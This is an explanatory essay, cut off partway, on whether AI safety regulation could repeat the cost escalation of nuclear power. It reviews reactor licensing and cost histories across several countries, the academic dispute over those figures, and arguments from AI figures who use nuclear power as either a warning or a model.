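# Could AI Safety Regulation Repeat the Cost Escalation of Nuclear Power?

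## The nuclear cost problem and why it is compared with AI

Between the late 1960s and the 1980s, nuclear power plants in the United States became many times more expensive to build, and by the end of the 1970s American electricity companies had stopped ordering new ones. Economists and engineers still disagree about how much of the increase came from safety regulation and how much from the way companies designed, managed and financed the plants. In recent years this disagreement has become part of debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some investors and policy writers cite nuclear power as a useful technology that safety rules made unaffordable, and warn governments against repeating the mistake. Others, including some from AI companies, cite the nuclear industry as evidence that organizations can run a dangerous technology carefully, and want AI companies to work in a similar way.

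### How American utilities licensed, built and paid for reactors

Almost every power reactor is a light water reactor, in which uranium fuel heats ordinary water and the heat makes steam that turns a generator. Designers worry most about a loss of cooling. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so if a pipe bursts and the water escapes, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. A plant therefore needs cooling systems that keep working when other parts fail. These systems add heavily to construction costs, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an analysis from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington.

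A utility (a company that supplies a region with electricity) needed two permissions from the federal government to build and run a reactor. It first applied for a construction permit, based on a preliminary design and a study of the site. Engineers completed the detailed design during construction. Near the end, the utility applied for an operating licence, which it needed before it could load fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran this procedure until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over. Several years passed between the two permissions, and in that time the regulator could learn something new about accidents and change its requirements. By then the builders might have poured the foundations and installed half the pipes.

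Private investors owned most of these utilities. A utility sold bonds and shares to fund a plant, paid interest for years before it earned anything, and then asked a state commission for permission to recover the cost through customers' bills. If the commission refused, shareholders bore the loss. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *Financing the Nuclear Future* describes persistent cost overruns and delays at these companies.

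Construction overruns raise the cost of nuclear electricity more than that of most other kinds of electricity because construction makes up so much of the total. IFP attributes 60 to 80 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity to construction. For a gas plant, fuel can account for up to 70 percent of the cost. The MIT nuclear engineer Jacopo Buongiorno told the MIT Climate Portal that the cost of nuclear electricity "is primarily the cost of the plant."

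### Rising costs and the words for them

Analysts usually compare plants by their *overnight cost* per kilowatt of capacity. This is what a plant would cost if it could be built overnight, so it excludes interest during construction. A large reactor has a capacity of roughly a million kilowatts, so at $1,000 per kilowatt its overnight cost would be about a billion dollars.

The measure allows comparison of plants financed on different terms, but it leaves out much of the cost of a slow project. The standard example is Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which came online in 2023 and 2024. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, the policy scholar Roger Pielke puts their full cost at about $35 billion, or about $15,700 per kilowatt. IFP puts their overnight cost at about $8,000 per kilowatt and attributes the difference to financing.

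American nuclear plants begun in the late 1960s had overnight costs of $1,000 per kilowatt or less, in 2010 dollars. According to IFP, plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. The most expensive plant finished after 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, cost nearly $11,000 per kilowatt. Costs also rose within single projects. IFP cites a 1982 analysis of 75 American plants in which the final cost was two to four times the first estimate. In Washington State, the estimate for a group of plants rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion. The utility cancelled several and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds.

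In most manufacturing, by contrast, unit costs fall as firms gain experience. Economists measure this effect with a *learning rate*, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. If the first unit costs C and the learning rate is L, then after d doublings a unit costs C × (1 − L)^d. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the fourth unit costs 64 percent as much as the first. The learning rate is negative when cost rises with experience, and at minus 20 percent the fourth unit costs 144 percent as much as the first. The usual way to get a positive rate in construction is *standardization*, building the same design repeatedly, preferably with the same firms, so that crews and suppliers don't have to start over each time.

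A *back-fit* is a new safety requirement that a regulator applies to a plant that is already licensed, under construction or running. IFP illustrates why late changes cost so much with the example of a pipe that has to pass through a beam. An engineer can allow for the hole in advance at almost no expense. Once the factory has made the beam, workers must cut and reinforce it on site, or engineers must reroute the piping, which disturbs everything near it while other crews stand idle. A nuclear site can have 5,000 people waiting. Back-fits continued to cause problems after the 1970s. In 2009, after the NRC ruled that new reactors must withstand an aircraft strike, Westinghouse had to change the containment building of its AP1000 reactor, seven years after it had applied for approval of the design. The change affected the Vogtle project and another in South Carolina, both already in progress.

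The last term, *regulatory ratchet*, is as much a theory as a definition. It describes a process in which regulators add safety requirements easily and rarely remove them, so costs rise without a matching fall in risk. Evidence that rules have accumulated is not enough to establish a ratchet. It is also necessary to show that the added rules did little to reduce risk, which is much harder.

### Nuclear power as a warning

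The best-known signed statement of the warning is a manifesto in favour of technology by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, which Fortune (2023) covered in October of that year. The website AI for Less Suffering reproduces the relevant passages. Andreessen writes that the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until someone has shown it to be safe, "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power", and ranks the result among the worst mistakes of Western society. He also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". The reasoning in both cases is that harm from a technology that never arrives counts as much as harm from one that goes wrong, but regulators neglect it because nobody sees it.

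Other writers draw a similar lesson but blame different things. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* holds that the nuclear industry "froze" when state governments began to regulate it in response to public fears. That gets the institutions wrong, since reactor safety was a federal responsibility and the states acted mainly through electricity prices and the choice of sites. An OODA Loop article also uses the AEC as a cautionary tale but blames government ownership, saying that the agency put weapons ahead of cheap electricity. That account is consistent with strict safety rules for private companies.

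AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* offers a calmer version of the comparison, as a forecast. It describes an imaginary person in 1978 who thinks nuclear power is so important that only a dramatic upheaval could stop it. Regulation stifled that one field without such an upheaval, and the rest of society carried on. The author thinks people should give more weight to a similarly boring future for AI.

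Some serious energy writers who do not write about AI defend the premise that regulation made reactors more expensive. Ted Nordhaus, in the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, criticizes progressive supporters of nuclear power for denying that regulation significantly affected costs. Pielke, in the first part of the same series on American reactors, attributes the cost escalation to policy choice and says it "was never inevitable".

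Nuclear power's decline had many causes besides regulation. The anti-nuclear movement, high interest rates, slower growth in electricity demand, poor management and the accidents themselves all plausibly contributed. According to the MIT Climate Portal, China, South Korea, India and Russia build plants for under $3,000 per kilowatt. Those countries regulate reactors too, so regulation as such cannot be the whole explanation for high costs. IFP assigns regulation a large role, but says only that the growth in labour costs was "at least partly" due to changing rules, and also mentions contractors who had no idea how hard nuclear construction would be.

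People who use the warning can fairly reply that regulation may still be the biggest of many causes, and that what made reactors expensive in the 1970s is a separate question from what would make them cheap now. The objection therefore does not refute the warning, but someone has to measure how much of the cost increase regulation caused before the comparison with AI can be very persuasive.

### Nuclear power as a model

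David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in an essay for *The Atlantic* in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, using layers of backup and slow planning so that a single human mistake cannot lead to disaster. He says OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but thinks that method is no longer good enough as the systems become more capable. Wallstreetcn's Chinese account of the essay, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds that in three and a half years at the company Robinson never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

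Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, presented this as a call for regulation, though it is not clear that it was one. The passages that reporters quote are about how laboratories should operate, and in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule. According to Wallstreetcn, however, he concluded that the push for safety can only come from outside the companies.

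A company can adopt a reactor operator's habits without being licensed. Full reactor-style regulation would require *pre-release approval*, meaning a developer could not release a model until a regulator permitted it. That goes well beyond a duty to disclose or report. But the habits and the regulation are harder to separate than they seem. According to IFP, the NRC imagined specific ways a plant could fail, layered several redundant systems to prevent each one, and changed the rules whenever engineers discovered a new way to fail. So the redundancy that Robinson admires also added to the cost, by IFP's account.

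In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion piece for *Live Science*, Akhil Bhardwaj argues that AI companies should copy the nuclear industry's system of self-regulation. Bhardwaj sees the largest firms as hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness pressures the rest to follow and an accident at any of them could damage them all. Bhardwaj writes that government regulation "remains essential" but thinks the companies could act sooner.

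Some of OpenAI's leaders supported nuclear-style oversight well before Robinson resigned. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power* covers a letter in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons, but it does not license power plants, so its history has little bearing on construction costs. Reactor regulation can be instructive even to people who do not believe in superintelligence. Heidy Khlaaf (2023), for example, calls the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence hypothetical and unproven in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*.

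A contributor to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, discussing a proposal for an AI commission like the NRC, thinks the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities, because tens of firms in many countries develop AI. However, the contributor is contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, and this contrast is a better argument against trying to stop AI from spreading than against inspecting the few companies with the most capable models.

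### What researchers have taken from nuclear regulation

Most academic work comparing AI with nuclear technology has focused on subjects other than power plant regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear precedents for AI. They fall into four groups: the early history of nuclear technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Only the last group deals mainly with the kind of rules that governed American power plants, and Hatz describes it as relatively new.

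The works in that group largely treat nuclear regulation as a source of mechanisms that AI regulation could borrow. Some recommend requiring developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, as reactor operators do. Others propose a single outside body with technical expertise, or a system for reporting incidents and near-misses. One looks at nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident, caps its liability and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Hatz calls the group "quite optimistic" about building on proven frameworks.

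Hatz's review does not mention construction costs, either as a lesson or as a difference between the two fields, though some of the 43 works it covers may touch on them. The two uses of the comparison have therefore developed largely separately. Researchers who want to borrow from the NRC look at how it controls risk, while people who think the NRC helped to ruin an industry tend to make their case in manifestos and opinion pieces.

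Hatz does make one point that helps the second camp. Much criticism of nuclear analogies rests on how different AI is from nuclear power, but drawing a cautionary lesson requires less similarity than copying an institution. Working out why an old failure would not recur is useful in itself. However, the historical record cannot show what would have happened in the 1970s with fewer rules.

### Four tests

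The claim that AI regulation could repeat the nuclear experience involves four separate questions that apply to both reactors and AI. A rule can do badly on one and well on the rest.

1. Do compliance costs rise over time? *Compliance cost* is what a firm spends, or loses through delay, because of a rule, beyond what it would have done anyway. A rule that is expensive from the start and stays that way may be a bad rule, but it is not a ratchet. Safety work that a company would have paid for without the rule does not count.

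2. Do rules change in mid-project? Reactors were badly exposed to this because they took so long to build. IFP put the minimum construction time at four years in the late 1960s and eight by the mid-1970s. In AI the equivalent would be a requirement that changes after a developer has started training a model, or after it has released one.

3. Do costs outrun risk reduction? Some of the added expense in nuclear power corrected real oversights. Until a utility proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near the San Andreas fault in California, designers had not taken earthquakes into account at all, as IFP point out. Spending of that kind can be large and still be worth it, so a rising bill settles nothing until someone sets it against the accidents it prevents.

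4. Does useful output fall as a result? For reactors this means plants that utilities cancelled or never ordered, and for AI it would mean models or services that people would have benefited from and did not get, or got late. The difficulty lies in the words "as a result". A utility that abandoned a half-built reactor in the early 1980s might have been facing new safety requirements, high interest rates and weak demand for electricity all at the same time.

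## How nuclear costs moved in different countries

If safety regulation by itself made reactors expensive, costs should have risen steeply in every country that regulated them. Economists long couldn't check this because they had detailed cost figures only for the United States and France. For *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. These made up 58 percent of all reactors built, compared with 26 percent in the main earlier studies. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, and their paper started a debate that has not been fully settled.

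### The seven-country figures

To compare costs across decades and currencies, the researchers first removed inflation from each country's figures with that country's GDP deflator, an index of prices across the whole economy. They then converted the results into dollars at 2010 exchange rates. Pielke, who describes the procedure, notes that it keeps yearly swings in exchange rates out of the comparison. A country's trend therefore depends on its own price index, and the exchange rate affects only the level. The deflator does not correct for price changes particular to construction, such as building wages rising faster than other prices.

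The table gives costs per kilowatt. The dollar figures come from the seven-country data, as Pielke reports them. The French figures are in 2010 euros, include engineering, and come from *The costs of the nuclear power sector* (2012) by the Cour des Comptes, France's national audit office.

| Country | Earlier commercial reactors | Later reactors | Construction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 (1960s) | Up to nearly $11,000 (finished after 1979) | From 40–60 months to 150–200 |
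| France | €1,070 (Fessenheim, 1978) | €2,060 (Chooz, 2000); €1,370 (Civaux, 2002) | From about 63 months to about 126 |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (begun by the late 1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) | About 48 months on average |
| South Korea | About $3,500 (begun 1972) | $1,690 (begun 1997); $1,762–2,061 (begun 2008–2013) | From 50–58 months in the 1990s and 2000s to 72–79 |

The American rise is far steeper than any other in the table, and it was uneven across plants. Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the study, reports that St. Lucie-2 in Florida took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt. The most expensive American plants cost more than three times as much under the same federal regulator.

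Japan's first reactors were small or imported and very expensive. A 10-megawatt demonstration unit cost about $12,400 per kilowatt, and a British gas-cooled reactor about $6,500. Costs then fell sharply, and rose again from the 1980s. The researchers themselves have described this record in two ways. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, Nordhaus lists Japan among the countries with "stable or declining costs", but in *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (Reimers, 2016), Lovering names it among those with rising costs. In *An analysis of the historical trends in nuclear power plant construction costs*, Matsuo and Nei (2019) used documents that Japanese utilities had filed with the government, and found that unit costs rose between 1975 and 1980 and then showed no significant trend. The rise coincided with a national programme called "improvement and standardization",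 which is evidence against the expectation that standardization cuts costs straight away.

From all this Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend associated with nuclear technology."

### The dispute over the study

The first reply came from the researchers whose work the study had described as incomplete. Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman had written the standard analysis of American costs, and Arnulf Grubler had written the French one. In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016), they objected above all to the use of overnight costs, which leave out interest and so understate the cost of slow projects.

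To estimate this effect, suppose a builder spends money evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r. The finished plant then costs (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT) times its overnight cost. At 5 percent interest, that multiplier is about 1.14 for a five-year project and 1.45 for a fourteen-year one, which would turn an elevenfold American rise into roughly a fourteenfold one. In South Korea, construction lengthened from about 50 months to at most 79, which at the same interest rate would add only 6 or 7 percent to the cost of the later plants.

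Lovering told Reimers that the team left out interest because financing varies so much between countries that it would have hidden the trends in construction itself. She added that American overnight costs rose even after correcting for longer construction. Her defence is reasonable for a comparison of trends, but the omission matters more for a study of regulation, because delay is one of the main ways a rule can raise costs.

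Koomey and colleagues also accused the study of choosing its data selectively. They said its reactor-by-reactor figures for France left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs, and that a chart comparing nuclear power with renewables omitted West Germany, Canada and India, where costs had all risen. They also complained that the data were not public, though the Breakthrough Institute's summary page offers them for download. Lovering responded to the charge of selectivity in the interview, saying that the study openly shows rising costs in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan. She said that a rival data set included only one British plant, the most expensive in the country.

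The objection to including demonstration reactors is more serious. The study includes small American reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s, and the "turnkey" plants of 1964 to 1967, which manufacturers sold at a fixed price. Costs fell within both groups. Koomey and colleagues said that reactors of a few tens or hundreds of megawatts reveal little about building 1,000-megawatt plants after 1970. They are right, and the point applies equally to Japan's early decline in costs. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power*, a conference version of the study by Yip, Lovering and Nordhaus, indexed each country's costs to its first non-demonstration reactor. This stops demonstration reactors from distorting the baseline but leaves the turnkey plants in. Without the early reactors, South Korea is the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell.

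In a second reply, *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues pointed out that people use "cost escalation" to mean either a rise in cost from earlier plants to later ones or an overrun, the gap between a single plant's estimated and final cost. A country could overrun every budget by half and still have flat costs if its estimates were equally optimistic each time. In their sample of 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97 percent overran their estimates. The median overrun was 65 percent, and the average was 117 percent, compared with averages of 71 percent for hydroelectric dams and 8 percent for wind farms.

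Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) answered both groups in *Apples and oranges*. They accused the critics of confusing trends in actual costs with how actual costs compared with estimates, and argued that national differences in finance would obscure any signal from construction costs. They are correct on the first point, because high overruns, although bad for investors, do not contradict a finding about trends.

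*Better late than never, but never late is better*, a later study by Portugal-Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues, repeated the analysis with several of the critics' corrections. They started largely from the seven-country data, added China and other newcomers, and dropped demonstration reactors. For 380 light water reactors, they found that the average overnight cost rose from $1,723 per kilowatt in the 1960s to $2,637 in the 2000s, while average construction time rose from 4.6 years to 10.6. Delay beyond five years accounted for more than 18 percent of the total cost on average, assuming a 10 percent discount rate. They regard their results as contradicting Lovering's, but they also found that the pattern differs by country, which they attribute to national policies and regulation.

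Both sides accept that countries differed greatly, and Koomey and colleagues criticize the study for drawing one global curve through them. The two sides still dispute whether any country has made its reactors cheaper. One well-documented case would refute the claim that escalation is inherent in the technology, so the quality of the South Korean figures, and later the Chinese ones, is very important.

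### Two versions of the French record

France had most of the advantages that American utilities lacked. One state-owned company, Électricité de France (EDF), ordered reactors in long series and managed their construction itself. Yet Grubler (2010) found in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* that costs rose substantially, and called this "negative learning by doing".

At that time no public source gave the cost of each French reactor, so Grubler estimated the costs from EDF's total investment for each year, the construction dates, and a typical pattern of spending over a project's life. He used a computer model to find the reactor costs that best fitted the yearly totals. *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler 2012), a later account, says costs rose about 2.5-fold, from about 4,000 to 10,000 francs per kilowatt in 1998 money. The increase is close to threefold if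 the last four reactors, which used a new design called N4, are included.

In January 2012 France's Cour des Comptes published official costs for each pair of reactors. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012) compared these costs with Grubler's estimates. Grubler's estimates were accurate for the early plants but too high for the later ones. Official costs rose by an average of 3.76 percent a year, compared with 8.97 percent in Grubler's model. They rose by a factor of 1.5 between the first plant and the last, compared with the factor of about 3.5 that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque take from Grubler's 2010 paper.

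The number of reactors doubled almost five times between the first two and all 58. Over that span, the 1.5-fold cost rise in the official data implies a learning rate of about minus 9 percent, or a cost increase of about 9 percent per doubling. Grubler's 3.5-fold rise implies a learning rate of about minus 29 percent. The official data therefore still show costs rising, but far less than Grubler found.

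The factor of 1.5 makes the increase look a little small because it ends at Civaux, the cheaper of the two N4 plants. Measured to Chooz, which EDF finished two years earlier, the factor is almost 2. Including the engineering costs that Koomey and colleagues complained were missing does not change the trend much. When the Cour des Comptes adds them, the rise from Fessenheim to Chooz is still about 1.9-fold, and the rise to Civaux drops to 1.3-fold. Costs also varied a great deal within one design, so any trend drawn from so few pairs of reactors is rough. Two pairs of the same type came into service in 1981, Gravelines 3 and 4 at €856 per kilowatt and Tricastin 3 and 4 at €1,247.

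The French sources disagree more seriously about the cause. The Cour des Comptes attributes the rising cost largely to increasingly strict safety standards. Grubler thinks safety improvements had little influence. In his account, EDF wanted larger reactors, French manufacturers wanted more French equipment, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted technological leadership, and together they altered a proven American design until crews could no longer apply what they had learned on earlier reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque blame the move to larger reactors most, though they also find that reactors with better safety records cost more.

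These explanations overlap, since a new design usually brought both a larger reactor and new safety features. But France at least shows that costs can rise, and safety can improve, without American-style regulation. The country had no independent safety authority until 2006, four years after the last of these reactors. EDF added safety improvements to each new series on its own. If the auditors are right, safety was expensive in France too, but it cost far less than in the United States.

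### South Korea's repeated design

South Korea started late and skipped small experimental reactors. It bought its first commercial unit, Kori-1, from the American company Westinghouse. In 1984 the government launched the Korean Standard Nuclear Plant programme, which fixed a single design and built it repeatedly. One state-owned company, now called Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, owns and operates all the plants and, according to the Breakthrough Institute, also designs and builds them.

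Building the same design repeatedly can save money because engineers reuse drawings, suppliers can count on the next order, and the regulator reviews a design it already knows. A single owner can also pass lessons from a finished plant to the team that builds the next. Pielke credits this consistency with cutting South Korea's costs by about half between 1972 and 1997. When the country moved to a larger model, the APR-1400, reactors cost somewhat more and took longer to build, partly because of a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts. France's costs had risen more than this when EDF changed designs.

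Gilbert and colleagues doubt that the decline in Korean costs means much. Recent Korean reactors cost around $2,000 per kilowatt, at the high end of what other countries paid in the 1970s. On this view, South Korea began with an expensive import and its costs then fell to a normal level. That is a fair description of the figures, but South Korea still did better than countries where costs began at a normal level and then rose.

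The bigger problem is that outsiders cannot verify the Korean costs, which the utility supplied privately and no independent auditor has checked. Gilbert and colleagues noticed that the study gives the number of Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 or 28 in different places, while the country had only 24 in 2014. They suspect that some of the "completed" costs were estimates for plants still under construction. This would affect the most recent reactors but not the long decline in costs before them. Construction times are much easier to check because the International Atomic Energy Agency records them. South Korea's were short, which makes low costs believable but doesn't prove any particular figure.

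### China

China is a second and much larger example of falling costs. It had 58 operating reactors in 2024 and has approved about ten more a year since 2022. In *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) used public sources to compile the costs of Chinese plants over time. They found that construction costs had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed largely stable since. By their figures, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France over roughly four decades.

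Other versions of the Chinese figures show a larger fall in cost. Pielke, using the same data set, contrasts about $5,180 per kilowatt for Daya Bay, an imported French plant begun in 1987, with about $1,300 for recent reactors of the domestic Hualong One design, a fall of three quarters in 2010 dollars. In a seminar at Harvard, Shangwei Liu, the paper's first author, gave a more cautious figure of about $2,000 per kilowatt for the Hualong One in China (*Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*). Different base years explain only part of the gap between the two Hualong One figures.

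The paper attributes most of the fall to domestic manufacturing. China at first imported reactors and made only the simpler conventional parts, while Chinese firms did the civil engineering. Between 2005 and 2010 its factories began making safety-critical components. Some Chinese-made parts, including tubes, ring cranes and charging pumps, cost half as much as the imported versions. The paper plots each plant's cost against the share of its contracts that went to Chinese firms, and cost falls steadily as the share rises. But the share rose over time, as did experience, the size of the programme and much else, so the plot cannot prove that domestic parts caused the whole decline.

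Liu tested some of the other possible explanations and found little support for them. Larger reactors were not noticeably cheaper, and the second reactor of a pair was not built faster than the first. Firms that poured concrete and raised buildings became quicker with experience, but firms that installed equipment became slower, perhaps because the equipment kept changing. The most standardized domestic model showed some learning, but this is hard to separate from the effects of switching to Chinese parts and building four or six units on one site. This is weaker support for the benefits of repetition than South Korea seems to offer.

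The paper praises stable regulation and never recommends weaker rules. It credits China's centralized system with keeping requirements steady and coordinating standard designs. It calls safety "a paramount concern" and asks for a stable, harmonized framework for safety and licensing, partly to win public support. However, it does not measure regulation the way it measures domestic content, so its conclusion about stable rules is a judgement from history.

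China tightened reactor safety after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. It was already building reactors of newer French and American designs, and after the accident it worked with French and American partners to adopt advanced safety features faster. It also developed advanced models of its own. The first reactors of the new designs cost more and took longer to build. At Taishan, which uses the French design, the final cost was about 70 percent above the initial one. Costs across China's reactors as a whole nevertheless stayed largely stable. According to the available numbers, a serious accident abroad and a change to safer technology did not cause anything like the American cost escalation.

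Those numbers are uncertain. Liu drew them from news reports, industry publications, statistical yearbooks, interviews and environmental assessments. He tried to use final costs, but environmental assessments are written before construction or operation, so some of their totals may be forecasts. He then converted total investment to overnight cost by assuming 3.5 percent interest for every project. He said audited data are "basically impossible everywhere" to obtain. He thinks Korea's experience was probably similar to China's, but he does not read Korean and could not check the Korean figures.

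### Seven explanations and too few countries

Writers have offered at least seven reasons why some countries kept costs down: lighter regulation, stable regulation, state ownership, central authority, domestic supply chains, low wages and weak local opposition. Most are plausible, but their effects are hard to separate.

Lighter regulation is the explanation that would most help critics of safety rules. Portugal-Pereira and colleagues attribute short construction times in China and Japan partly to fast licensing, limited public participation and poor regulation of nuclear safety, but they take this claim from other writers and do not test it. South Korea's parts scandal raises some doubt about how well inspectors enforced the rules there. Nobody has compared how strict the safety rules are across these countries on a common scale, so lighter regulation remains a possible but unmeasured explanation.

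There is better evidence that the timing and spread of changes matter. In her interview with Reimers, Lovering compared how the American and French nuclear industries responded to two accidents. After Three Mile Island, American utilities had to devise separate solutions because their plants all differed. France also had many reactors under construction after Chernobyl, but EDF could apply a small set of solutions to all of them, and costs rose more slowly. If she is right, a new safety requirement costs much less in an industry with few designs. The effect of regulation on costs would then depend on standardization, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the increase each caused.

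State ownership alone does not predict the trend in nuclear costs, though a state-owned builder may borrow cheaply and wait longer for its money. South Korea, China and France all had state ownership, but France's costs still rose. By Koomey and colleagues' reading, costs also rose in Canada, where a public company built most of the reactors. Private regional companies built most of Japan's reactors, and costs there rose far less than in the United States.

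Central authority makes it easier to standardize reactors if the people in charge want to, but it also spreads their mistakes across the whole country. Grubler describes a small group of French state engineers who could agree on a plan and carry it out. EDF also acted as its own engineering firm, and one former head of the company said its cost control extended to the beefsteak in the site canteens. But the same concentration of power let a few institutions replace a reactor design that worked.

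Supply chains better explain why costs fell where components had been imported at high prices than why they rose in the United States, which made its own components from the start. Low wages are evidently not enough to explain China's low costs. Liu remarked that everything in China is cheap, including its solar panels, but the Hualong One costs about twice as much in Pakistan, where wages are lower still. The Pakistani price may, however, include an exporter's profit and the expense of working in a new country.

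*Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) is the most careful test of local opposition. Its hypothesis was that strong local governments slow construction, because neighbours bear most of the risk from a reactor while the whole country shares the benefit. The paper used construction time because the cost data were too contested. After controlling for many details of reactor design, it found that a country one standard deviation more decentralized took about 9.5 percent longer to build a reactor, or eight months for a typical large one. The result disappeared when the paper compared only reactors of the same model. Many models exist in only one country or a few similar ones, so decentralization varied little in that comparison.

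The same difficulty affects all seven explanations, as a simple comparison of five countries makes clear.

| Country | State-owned builder | Central direction | Repeated designs | Cost trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly no | No | No | Rose about tenfold |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes, with changes between series | Rose between 1.3-fold and 2-fold |
| Japan | Mostly no | Partly | Partly | Rose, then levelled off |
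| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fell, then rose slightly |
| China | Yes | Yes | Partly | Fell, then levelled off |

South Korea and China share state ownership, central direction and growing domestic industries, while the United States lacked state ownership, central direction and repeated designs. Because these factors occur together, we cannot tell from these countries alone which ones mattered. Adding more reactors from the same countries helps less than it seems to, because a feature such as state ownership belongs to a whole country. For testing such a feature, the 349 reactors are closer to seven observations. With seven explanations and seven or eight countries, many different combinations of causes fit the record equally well.

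Comparing countries shows that regulation alone did not make the rise in American costs inevitable. France's costs also rose, despite stable rules and a single builder, so good institutions did not guarantee flat costs either. Estimating how much the American rules added to costs requires comparing plants within the United States, which share the same national institutions.

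## What reactor statistics and cost accounts attribute to regulation

American reactors begun in the same year, under the same federal rules, could differ sevenfold in cost. Among plants begun in 1968, overnight costs ranged from $543 per kilowatt at Zion 2 in Illinois to $3,792 at Shoreham in New York, in 1982 dollars, according to the US Energy Information Administration's 1986 report *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs*. Researchers have used such differences to look for the causes of high costs. Some compared dozens of plants statistically, while others broke down the accounts of a typical plant to see which costs had grown. None could measure the burden of regulation directly, so their results depend heavily on the proxies they chose.

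### Regressions on American plants

The early studies used regression, which estimates how cost varies with one feature of a plant while holding the other measured features fixed. Mooz's *Cost analysis of light water reactor power plants* (1978), written for the research organization RAND, applied it to 39 plants. RAND's later *A Second Cost Analysis of Light Water Reactor Power Plants* used more and better data. Other researchers refined the method over the next two decades, and the University of Chicago's *The Economic Future of Nuclear Power* (2004) reviews their results.

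A simplified version of their equations is:

ln(cost per kilowatt) = a + b × (year) + c × ln(builder's experience) + d × ln(size) + other features

The other features included the region, whether the plant had a cooling tower, and whether it shared a site with another reactor. If b is 0.10, cost rises by about 10.5 percent a year among otherwise similar plants. Most of the researchers attributed b to regulation because they knew federal safety rules were multiplying but had no good measure of how demanding the rules were.

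Three studies tried to measure regulation more directly. Paik and Schriver scored each federal rule from 1 to 4 for its likely impact and added up the scores for the rules each plant had faced, including those issued during construction. Canterbery and his co-authors counted the rules in force. Komanoff used the total capacity of the nuclear industry, which he thought captured the social pressures that lead to new standards.

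| Study | Plants | Stand-in for regulation | Cost increase | Builder's learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mooz (1979) | 54, permits by 1972 | Permit date | 24% a year | 11% |
| Paik and Schriver (1979) | 65, permits 1967–1974 | Scored index of rules | 15.6% a year | 22% |
| Komanoff (1981) | 46, completed 1971–1978 | Industry capacity | 49% per doubling | 7% |
| Zimmerman (1982) | 41, completed 1968–1980 | Year the utility announced the plant | 11% or 18% a year | About 5% |
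| Cantor and Hewlett (1988) | 67, due to open before 1986 | Construction start | 10.6% a year | None for contractors |
| McCabe (1996) | 90, completed by 1988 | Permit date | 17.3% a year | About 6% for contractors, 30% for utilities |
| Canterbery (1996) | 53 | Number of rules | 11.1% for each 10% more rules | 13% |

IFP puts the actual cost increase at ninefold over about ten years. Mooz's rate of 24 percent a year would multiply costs by 8.6 in ten years, accounting for nearly all of that increase. Cantor and Hewlett's rate of 10.6 percent a year would multiply them by 2.7, leaving most of the increase to be explained by other causes.

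Some of the spread comes from how the rates were calculated. Komanoff also measured the increase against dates instead of industry capacity, and from the same 46 reactors he got 23.6 percent a year using permit dates and 13.1 percent using completion dates. Nearly all of the reactors received their permits within four years, but utilities finished them over seven, so using permit dates spreads the same increase over fewer years. The University of Chicago review also gives Paik and Schriver's result as a 69.2 percent rise between 1967 and 1974, which doesn't match their annual rate. That rate would compound to about 176 percent over seven years.

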